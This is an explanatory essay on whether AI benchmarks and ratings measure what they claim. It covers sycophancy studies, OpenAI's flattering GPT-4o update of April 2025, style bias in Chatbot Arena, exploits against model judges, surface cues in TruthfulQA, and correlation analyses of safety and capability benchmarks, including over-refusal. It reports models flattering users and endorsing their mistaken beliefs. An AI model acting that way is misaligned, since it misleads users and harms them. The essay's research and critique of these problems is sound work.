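Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably remove sycophancy. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models with a user who held a false belief. With reasoning turned on, all three moved less often from a correct answer to an uncertain one, but more often from an uncertain answer to the user's wrong one. Telling Qwen not to be sycophantic raised its share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points.

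A model that agrees with a user's wrong opinion may still have the information it needs to answer correctly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identified a small set of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, that carry the user's opinion to the place where the model produces its answer. Disabling these heads greatly reduced sycophancy but left factual accuracy largely intact. A low score on questions that contain a user's wrong opinion is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the facts, but good evidence of how it will respond to a mistaken user.

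### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It initially thought that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects, so the clicks probably contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause.

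Before the launch, the new model looked good on the standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' approval and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial showed that users who tried the model liked it, but this was weak evidence that the update would be good for them. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first account, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Asking the same users again some weeks later might have helped, but someone whom a model has encouraged in a bad plan may still approve of the model.

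### Correcting a public ranking for style

Chatbot Arena turns people's votes into a ranking with the preference formula of Rule 4, giving each model one number for its strength. If voters like long or heavily formatted answers, a model can rise by writing them. In August 2024 the site's researchers added a correction. They extended the formula to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄)

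where θ is a model's strength and the four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Fitting the strengths and the weights w together separates the votes that style predicts from those that it doesn't. Length had by far the largest weight, about 0.25 per standard deviation, while the other three were around 0.03 or less.

Suppose one model beats another in 60 per cent of votes, and its answers are always longer by one standard deviation. Its log odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Length accounts for 0.25 of that, which leaves 0.16, so we would expect the model to win about 54 per cent of votes if the answers were of equal length. In the real ranking, the correction moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini down and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B up.

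The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. A longer answer to a question about sleep may win because it includes a useful warning about caffeine, but the regression doesn't distinguish that warning from padding. The site's researchers acknowledged that length may go together with quality. The method also leaves other habits uncorrected, such as an agreeable tone, which a count of headings doesn't measure.

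The original ranking better predicts which model's answers voters will prefer as written. The corrected ranking is closer to the quality of the content, assuming length and formatting add little value themselves. An experiment would be more convincing than either ranking. Editors could pad or shorten the same answers without changing their information, and new voters could compare the versions.

### When the rater is a model

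Evaluators often replace human raters with a language model, which is cheaper and can read thousands of answers in an hour. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists biases that earlier researchers had found in these model judges. A judge may favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, because it is long, or because the judge wrote it.

The effect of position is the easiest to measure. If an answer wins 70 per cent of comparisons when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second, coming first adds 20 percentage points, and the average of 60 per cent is a fairer estimate. Self-preference is harder to establish. In the olympiad marking by Petrov and colleagues, o3-mini scored its own proofs far too high, but it inflated QwQ's scores just as much, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation.

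A reference answer or marking scheme usually helps a judge, but it can create new biases. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 as a judge on 1,056 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. A reference answer raised its accuracy from 69.2 to 74.0 per cent. They then had another model rewrite the weaker answer in each pair, keeping its meaning, to exploit the reference. On these altered pairs, the judge was 1.7 percentage points less accurate with the reference than without it.

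A separate set of harder tasks tested for particular biases. Judges gave undeserved credit to answers that copied the style of the reference, for instance with phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be" in mathematics. They also penalised valid solutions that took a different route, and attempts to exploit this succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time against the reasoning model QwQ-32B. When judges used marking schemes, they overlooked faults that the scheme didn't mention. They also gave similar marks on criteria that should have been separate, perhaps because a good impression on one carried over to the others.

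Since the researchers designed these answers to fool the judges, the failure rates don't apply to ordinary answers. The failure rates matter more when developers use a judge's scores as a training reward, because training makes any style the judge overrates more common. The same happens when the rewards come from human raters.

### A truthfulness test that rewards manner

A test with an answer key can also reward a manner of speaking. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and its current version asks a model to choose between a true answer and a false one. Of the true answers, 25 per cent open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6 per cent of the false ones. Someone who always picked the answer that opens with a negation, and guessed when both or neither did, would score

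0.5 + (0.25 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.595

or about 60 per cent, without reading a single question.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built a slightly better guesser, a simple classifier that used only six surface features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its number of words, their average length and how varied they are. The classifier picked out the true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy, which fell to 62.5 per cent without the count of negations.

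Post-training can encourage these habits. If a model has learned to begin with "No, there is no evidence that" and to add a qualification, its answers will often sound like the true ones on this test. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a similar weakness, because "can't be determined" is the right answer to half of its questions. In HaluEval, a test for invented facts, the cue is brevity instead. The false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, so a habit of preferring short answers would raise a model's score.

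The audit shows what a model could exploit, but not how much any particular model exploits it. Also, as Namjoo and colleagues say, a negation is often the natural reply to a misconception. If someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a good answer may well start with "no".

They therefore removed the pairs in which the cues were most useful. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, the six features predicted the truth only slightly better than chance. Fourteen open models kept roughly the same order as on the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961. The cues don't seem to explain most of the ranking, at least among these models.

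Training on the test is riskier. Namjoo and colleagues trained truth classifiers on nine models' internal representations of the TruthfulQA answers, then tried them on new questions where the false answer was negated and hedged and the true one was a plain statement. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 26.7 per cent of the time after training on the full test, and 45.0 per cent after training on the cleaned version. Five of the nine classifiers showed a statistically significant improvement with the cleaned version. Scoring worse than guessing when the phrasing is reversed indicates that a classifier had largely learned the phrasing.

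### What raters get right

Ratings and post-training are still useful. Lambert gives an example in which the base model Llama 3.1 405B continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush" and then drifts into other officials, fragments of news and the calendar for 2009. The text contains the right name but isn't a usable answer. A post-trained model of the same size gives a usable one, which names the president, adds his dates in office and stops.

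Post-training can improve the content of answers as well as their manner. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that raters preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a given text, the post-trained models invented information in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues' models also became more accurate when the reward was correctness itself. So post-training can improve accuracy or only the appearance of it, depending largely on whether correct answers earn a higher reward than answers that only seem correct.

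Clarity is also part of a good answer for most purposes. A patient who can't follow a correct explanation of how to take a medicine may take the wrong dose. An evaluator who removes every effect of length, order and layout would ignore a difference that matters to that patient. Whether the habits in the opening table count as irrelevant variance depends on the construct. Layout, for example, is irrelevant when an evaluation measures whether a model gives the correct dose, but relevant when it measures how well the model explains it.

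For a few uses, approval is the construct, as when a company wants to know which of two voices its customers enjoy more. Even then, the evaluator has to specify whose approval counts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users. An average vote can also hide a large group who dislike the winner.

The timing of the vote also matters. Immediate approval is a valid measure of whether people like an answer now, but it needs further support as a measure of whether the answer helped them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites one study in which sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair relationships, and another in which it hindered people from correcting misconceptions in a technical task. Users may also want both warmth and accuracy, which can conflict in training. *When Helpfulness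 Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, which reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Judging answers when nobody has the right one

Ratings are most tempting where no answer key exists, as with advice on whether to vote for a new tax. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, propose an alternative that they take from stated-preference economics. Economists in this field ask people what they would pay for things that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. They have no market price to check the answers against, so they developed other tests of whether to believe them. Alexander and Kling turn these into questions about a model:

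| Concept | What to ask about a language model |
|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the task pose the question it claims to, or could the model be recalling it? |
| Theoretical validity | Do the answers respond to what should matter, and ignore what shouldn't? |
| Convergent validity | Do different prompts, formats and scoring methods agree? |
| Criterion validity | Does what the model says match what it does when it acts? |
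| Reliability | Do the results survive repetition and new versions of the model? |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the setup reward telling users what they want to hear? |
| Consequentiality | Does the model behave differently when it takes the stakes to be real? |

The researchers tested part of the scheme with a published survey on water quality. Six models advised a four-person household on whether to vote for a policy that would improve rivers and cost the household a yearly tax for five years. The researchers combined three kinds of improvement, three regions, ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes, and asked for ten votes on each combination. They defined a policy's value as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes were yes.

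Nobody knows the right value, but some patterns in the answers would be mistakes whatever it is. Support should fall as the tax rises. A policy that does everything another does and more should be worth at least as much, and a richer household should be willing to pay at least as much as a poorer one.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the most basic of these tests. It voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes for a household earning $75,000, even at $3,000 a year. At that price, GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 per cent of the time, while support fell to 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. These last two also valued a larger region at least as much as the local area within it in every scored test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight.

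Haiku always voted for a tax of $3,000, but when the researchers asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. At least one of the two formats must misrepresent what the model would advise. A separate problem is that the newest models' values were about four and six times the average among people who took the original survey. People's answers can't be assumed correct either, but a gap that large needs an explanation.

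Alexander and Kling stress that passing the tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are right. A model could pass by recommending a fixed share of income, reduced with distance, without taking the rivers into account. It may also have been trained on enough economics to have learned which patterns the tests check for.

The study didn't test incentive compatibility, the concept closest to sycophancy. A habit of saying yes would produce the flat pattern Haiku showed. The researchers always listed "No" before "Yes" and plan to swap the order to see whether it explains the pattern.

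An evaluator could test for agreement in the same way, by changing facts about the user. If the household says it fishes in the river every weekend, good advice should probably value clean water more highly. If it says only that it has already told the neighbours it will vote yes, the advice should stay the same. The method also works for feedback on a poem. Nobody has the correct mark, but the poem should get the same one whether the user claims to have written it or found it in a magazine.

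## Whether the different scores measure the same thing

Claude Haiku 4.5's advice on the river tax changed with the format of the question, and results on whole benchmarks can change in the same way. Evaluators often treat a probability, a right answer, a sound argument and a rater's approval as measures of the same ability, so they expect a model that does well under one scoring rule to do well under the others.

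Comparing how models rank is one way to test whether different scores measure the same thing. If all the scoring rules measured one ability, models would rank in much the same order on every test of it, however the answers were scored. Often they don't, which suggests that a score partly reflects the method. This inference assumes that the tests concern the same concept and that their scores are reliable, since noise also changes rankings. Two tests with a reliability of 0.64 each can't be expected to correlate above √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.64, even if they measure exactly the same thing.

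### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Of these, 17 concern capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 concern safety. Benchmark authors describe their aims in many different ways, so the researchers gave each benchmark a label for its concept, such as "reasoning", "bias" or "refusal". For each pair of benchmarks, they then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

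ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If one test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D, four models have moved by one place and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The researchers dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model barely outscored the median one. On the other four, scores seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format. In bAbI, for example, the instructions specified a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52. Dropping these benchmarks makes the remaining 48 more trustworthy, but it also removes some of the clearest examples of scores that measure format-following, so the main results may understate the problem.

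Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked the models alike. Apart from summarization, capability benchmarks with different labels agreed about as well, so for these models a ranking by "knowledge" was much like a ranking by "reasoning". Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less than capability benchmarks with the same label. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower, and many pairs of refusal, bias and safety-detection benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

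Desai and colleagues also looked at single questions, using item response theory. This is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each item together. In the simplest version,

P(right answer) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and σ is the function from Rule 4. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 50 per cent chance on one of difficulty 1.

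For each pair among the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong marks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared how well the two versions predicted held-back answers by measuring the chance that each version rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this chance by 0.012 on average for capability benchmarks with the same label, and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label. Both gains are small, partly because both versions include item difficulty, which accounts for much of the prediction.

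### Does the format matter more than the concept?

Bias benchmarks provide good evidence that a benchmark's design affects its scores. Several of them score gender and race separately. If they measured gender bias and racial bias as such, the gender score from one benchmark should rank models much like the gender score from another. Desai and colleagues found instead that the average correlation was 0.72 higher between two scores from the same benchmark, such as gender and race on BBQ, than between two scores about the same group from different benchmarks.

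They then examined scoring formats on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They used a regression in which each observation was a pair of benchmarks. The outcome was how similarly the two ranked the models, and the predictors were whether they shared a format and whether they shared a concept. The coefficients depended on how the researchers grouped the formats:

| Grouping of formats | Shared format | Shared concept |
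|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free response with exact match, and model-judged free response | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Model-judged against everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

A positive coefficient means that pairs sharing that feature rank models more alike, holding the other feature constant. With three formats, sharing either feature predicts more similar rankings, but sharing a format has about twice the effect of sharing a concept. With two formats, divided by whether a model judged the answers, sharing a concept does not help predict similar rankings. Its coefficient is slightly negative, and the test showed no sign of a positive effect.

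These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because format and concept overlap almost completely. All the model-judged benchmarks in this comparison test refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, SGBench-mcq, uses another format. The two-way split by format therefore compares nearly all the refusal tests with everything else. Reasoning and comprehension tests count as sharing a format, so if they rank models similarly because stronger models do better on both, that similarity shows up in the regression as an effect of format.

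SGBench-mcq is the main test that could distinguish between the two explanations, but its results are mixed. It ranks models similarly to other multiple-choice tests, and its correlations with two reasoning benchmarks are about 0.5. But when predicting results on single questions, assuming separate abilities for the two tests in a pair helped more for those two pairs than it usually did for a safety test paired with a capability test. A better experiment would follow Campbell and Fiske's design and give each model the same harmful requests in every format.

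Format remained the stronger predictor when the researchers split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, and its lead was larger among the newer ones. It was also the stronger predictor when they used a different judge for four of the benchmarks. Neither check removes the overlap between judged answers and refusal.

The study also tests only part of the idea that all scoring rules measure one ability, because it compares final answers with judged responses but does not grade reasoning step by step. The disagreements between first-token and written answers, and between final answers and proofs, are separate evidence.

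### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it relies on a stereotype or because it misreads the text.

Suppose Model C has no stereotypes but overlooks the missing information in 40 of 100 such questions, naming the stereotyped person in 20 and the other person in 20. Model D makes no reading errors but follows a stereotype in 10 questions. C's accuracy is 60 per cent and D's is 90, so the unbiased model ranks lower on accuracy. Subtracting the non-stereotyped errors from the stereotyped ones gives 20 − 20 = 0 for C and 10 − 0 = 10 for D, which correctly identifies D as the biased model. BBQ has a separate bias score for this reason, but developers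 more often report the accuracy.

Desai and colleagues tested whether accuracy on BBQ is more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks or on other bias benchmarks. Ignoring signs, its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.23. They had reason to expect this, because an earlier study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues had also linked BBQ to reasoning.

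They found a similar difference of 0.14 for another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, which seemed to belong with knowledge. This result is less certain because they chose the test after seeing its correlations in the same data.

The finding about BBQ matters in practice because, as Desai and colleagues note, its accuracy score was the only bias result from their benchmark set reported in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. BBQ may still contain some information about bias. The models in their study ranged from very weak to very strong, so differences in reading and reasoning could easily hide differences in bias. Among models that all read the questions correctly, the remaining errors might be better evidence of stereotyping.

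### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Refusal benchmarks measure how often a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks measure how often it answers harmless ones that may look harmful. A model that declines everything gets 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second. In Desai and colleagues' data, the average correlation between the two kinds of score was −0.42, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Switching from one score to the other as the measure of "safety" would often reverse the ranking of two models.

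On single questions, using separate abilities improved predictions more for this combination than for any other, by 0.062. Desai and colleagues take this as a sign that the two concepts are distinct. They may be right, but a single trait, readiness to refuse, could also produce this pattern by raising one score and lowering the other. Their one-ability formula assumes that more ability always means more marks, so it can't represent such a trait unless the researchers first reverse one set of marks. They describe such a reversal for privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests.

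A correlation of −0.42 is also far from −1, so the scores may reflect a second skill, telling harmful requests from harmless ones. One model might decline 95 of 100 harmful requests and answer 95 of 100 harmless ones, while another declines 95 of the harmful requests but answers only 40 of the harmless ones. The first is much better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but an evaluator needs both scores to see this.

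### What else could explain the correlations

A general factor could make different abilities look alike. In a group of children aged 3 to 15, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because older children are taller and know more words, but height and vocabulary are still different things. Similarly, the open models in the study range from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and the larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything.

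A partial correlation removes the effect of such a factor. If two tests correlate at r, and each correlates at g with general ability, what remains is

(r − g²) / (1 − g²)

If two tests each correlate 0.9 with a general factor (g = 0.9), removing that factor reduces an overall correlation of 0.81 between them to zero, and one of 0.86 to 0.26. Reasoning and knowledge tests could therefore rank a mixed group of models similarly and still measure different things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove a general factor. Until someone does, the finding that the labels can't be told apart applies only to a broad mix of models.

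Loosely defined concepts could also produce the opposite result, low correlations between tests with the same label. "Reasoning" in this study covers school mathematics, law-school puzzles, and deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Two sound bias tests may also rank models differently because their authors define bias differently. Correlations alone can't show whether a test is bad or the test authors disagree about the concept.

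Some scores are also composites whose parts need not correlate. Doctors rate newborn babies on the Apgar scale by adding marks for five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. The total is useful because each sign matters, whether or not the signs usually occur together. A safety score that combines privacy, refusal and bias could be justified in the same way, though its author would have to defend the choice of parts and their weights. The item-level analysis suits such composites poorly because it assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmark data often differs from the human test data these methods were designed for.

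These objections weaken the claim that low correlations show tests are invalid, but they do less to support the assumption that scores are interchangeable. If two "bias" scores differ because the tests use different definitions of bias, a user still can't replace one with the other.

### Estimating the abilities behind the scores

Latent-factor models try to separate the general factor from narrower abilities. They explain many scores by a few abilities that nobody observes directly. With two abilities, a benchmark score x is

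x = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + error

where each λ, called a loading, is how strongly the score depends on that ability. If a test has loadings of 0.8 on reasoning and 0.1 on safety, a one-unit difference in reasoning changes the score eight times as much as a one-unit difference in safety.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the usual version of this approach goes wrong for language models, because the main "ability" it finds is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Another approach predicts performance from scaling laws, formulas that relate it to a model's size. It takes size into account but ignores measurement error, so it tends to fit the quirks of the particular benchmarks used. Kearns combines the two. In simplified form,

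θ = effect of size + remainder

x = λθ + error

so that size affects ability, ability affects the score, and the error term allows for faults in the benchmark. Two models of equal size can then differ in ability, and two models of equal ability can differ in score.

Kearns fitted all three approaches to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for open models. The combined version fitted better than the ordinary factor model after accounting for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach. This supports treating size as a cause of ability rather than as the ability itself. But the method requires knowing each model's size, which developers of closed models seldom publish.

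The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, works with single questions instead of benchmark totals. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) uses multidimensional item response theory, in which a question can depend on several abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives the general formula, which for two abilities becomes

P(right answer) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where a₁ and a₂ are how much the question depends on each ability, and a higher d makes it easier. Suppose a question from a safety test has a₁ = 1.5 for reasoning, a₂ = 0.2 for safety and d = 0. A model that is strong in reasoning (1) but weak in safety (−1) has a 79 per cent chance of answering correctly. With those abilities swapped, the chance is 21 per cent, so the safer model usually does worse on this "safety" question.

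Ai2 analysed the answers of 100 open models to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning and ten safety benchmarks. Without being told which benchmark was which, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as general reasoning and safety. Here are some of the benchmarks' correlations with each. The direction of such a scale is arbitrary, so the signs for safety are reversed here to make positive mean safer:

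| Benchmark | Intended subject | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusal and over-refusal | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ scores again correlate with reasoning scores. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone do harm, in subjects such as biology and computer security, and Ai2 counts failing to answer correctly as the safe result. A weak model can therefore look safe because it knows little. In Desai and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions. Marking those refusals as wrong makes caution indistinguishable from ignorance in the score.

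BenchMIRT was right 79 per cent of the time when predicting whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70 per cent for a method that used only the model's average on the benchmark. But the average was slightly better for ranking models on held-out questions. Extra dimensions therefore help predict individual answers but may not improve a leaderboard.

The two dimensions should not be taken as the basic abilities of language models. Ai2 analyzed reasoning and safety tests, so it was likely to find reasoning and safety dimensions, and it acknowledges that other benchmarks could produce different ones. The correlations are also somewhat inflated, because the estimated abilities come partly from the same answers as the benchmark scores. The analysis covers only models released by March 2025. Still, the BBQ result is more convincing because two quite different methods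 found it.

### What benchmark authors report

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if benchmark authors stated what they meant to measure and how they had checked it. Bean and colleagues examined how often they do. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, mostly covering 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

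They found that 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Of all the papers, 53.4 per cent gave some evidence of validity, 35.2 per cent compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most (61.2 per cent) treated their subject as a composite of several abilities, so the objection based on the Apgar scale applies to much of the field.

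The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, which is only moderate. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. It also records only what authors reported, so a benchmark with no stated evidence of validity may still be a good one.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark authors:

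1. Define the phenomenon, including what it leaves out.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for instance by testing format-following separately.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. State the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, with checks and a hidden set of items.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should.

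They apply these to GSM8K, whose problems require reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so they suggest rating how much each problem depends on each skill. They would also accept an answer such as 48 + 48/2 and let the scoring program calculate it, so that arithmetic slips don't affect the score. They judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics problems, but want people to take more care when extending that conclusion to logical reasoning.

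### Better definitions, smaller claims or rankings

Researchers disagree over which remedy should come first. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would start with definitions. They separate the broad idea people have in mind from an explicit definition, which must specify what would count as a real-world instance. They would build a test and collect scores only after settling that definition.

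Their example is text that demeans social groups. The explicit definition might list patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and the score would be the number of times they occur. People from those groups could object, without understanding the software, that the list leaves out slurs or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". A programming error that left one pattern out of the total would be a separate problem, which people who understand the software would have to find.

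Wallach and colleagues accept that this approach takes a lot of work. Bean and colleagues found that most authors already give a definition, so asking for one probably isn't enough. Authors often don't link the definition to things an evaluator can observe. Even a good link can't prevent every failure, because a developer may still report BBQ's accuracy when its bias score fits the definition better.

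In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues start, like Kane, with the claim someone wants to make and ask what evidence it needs. An evaluator can follow this advice with existing benchmarks by writing that a model "answers BBQ questions accurately" instead of "is unbiased". But such narrow claims may not help anyone. A bank that wants to know whether a model treats loan applicants fairly learns little from its accuracy on BBQ.

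Moritz Hardt, who studies the theory of machine-learning benchmarks, puts more weight on rankings than on scores. Scores often change when the conditions change, but the order of the models can stay the same, as it did when researchers re-created ImageNet. He and his colleagues have also argued that language models rank inconsistently partly because they have been prepared unequally for each test. They propose training every model on the same practice material before testing it on a benchmark, and report that rankings on different benchmarks then agree better.

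This is a good answer for someone choosing a base model to train further. It is less useful for someone who will use a finished model as it is, because the extra training changes the model being tested. A hospital also can't learn from a ranking whether even the best model is safe enough. Desai and colleagues compared rankings throughout, so their results for safety tests are direct evidence against relying on rankings for safety. Refusal and over-refusal tests often rank models in opposite orders, and no ranking can settle how much of each a user should want.

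The three remedies are compatible, but if an evaluator can manage only one, narrowing the claim to fit the evidence seems the best place to start. This requires no new data and shows which definitions or comparisons are missing.

### What the two accounts of validity imply

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* applies Borsboom's causal definition to benchmarks and notes that one benchmark may reflect several constructs. BBQ's accuracy could therefore count as a valid measure of both reasoning and bias, much as the careless geography quiz could count as a valid test of geography.

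The causal and argument-based accounts ask for different things from each of the four targets:

| Target | Causal account | Argument-based account |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Differences in what models have learned, for instance about grammar, must cause the differences in probability. | Matched sentence pairs support a claim about the errors tested. A claim about truth needs other evidence. |
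| Stability under change | The same ability must produce right answers across the versions. | The score supports a claim about the kinds of change tested, whatever produces the answers. |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning ability must cause sound steps. For faithfulness, the text must also report what caused the answer. | Sound steps support trusting the argument. A claim about the model's reasons needs tests that change those reasons. |
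| Rater approval | The quality being measured must cause the approval, and not only the length or tone of the answer. | Votes support predicting what similar raters will prefer. A claim about correctness needs a check against known answers. |

The accounts also differ on what would make two scores interchangeable. In the causal account, the same attribute must cause both. Correlation can't settle this, because model size could produce a high correlation, and noise or another influence could hide a shared cause. Researchers would have to change the attribute, for example by training a model to read more carefully, and see whether both scores changed.

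In the argument-based account, the assumption that different scores are interchangeable, like any other assumption, needs support only when a conclusion depends on it. A company can use customers' votes to choose the assistant they like best even if those votes don't agree with a mathematics score. But if a school uses the same votes to choose a mathematics tutor, it is assuming that they do agree, which it can check by having teachers mark the tutor's answers to its own pupils' questions.
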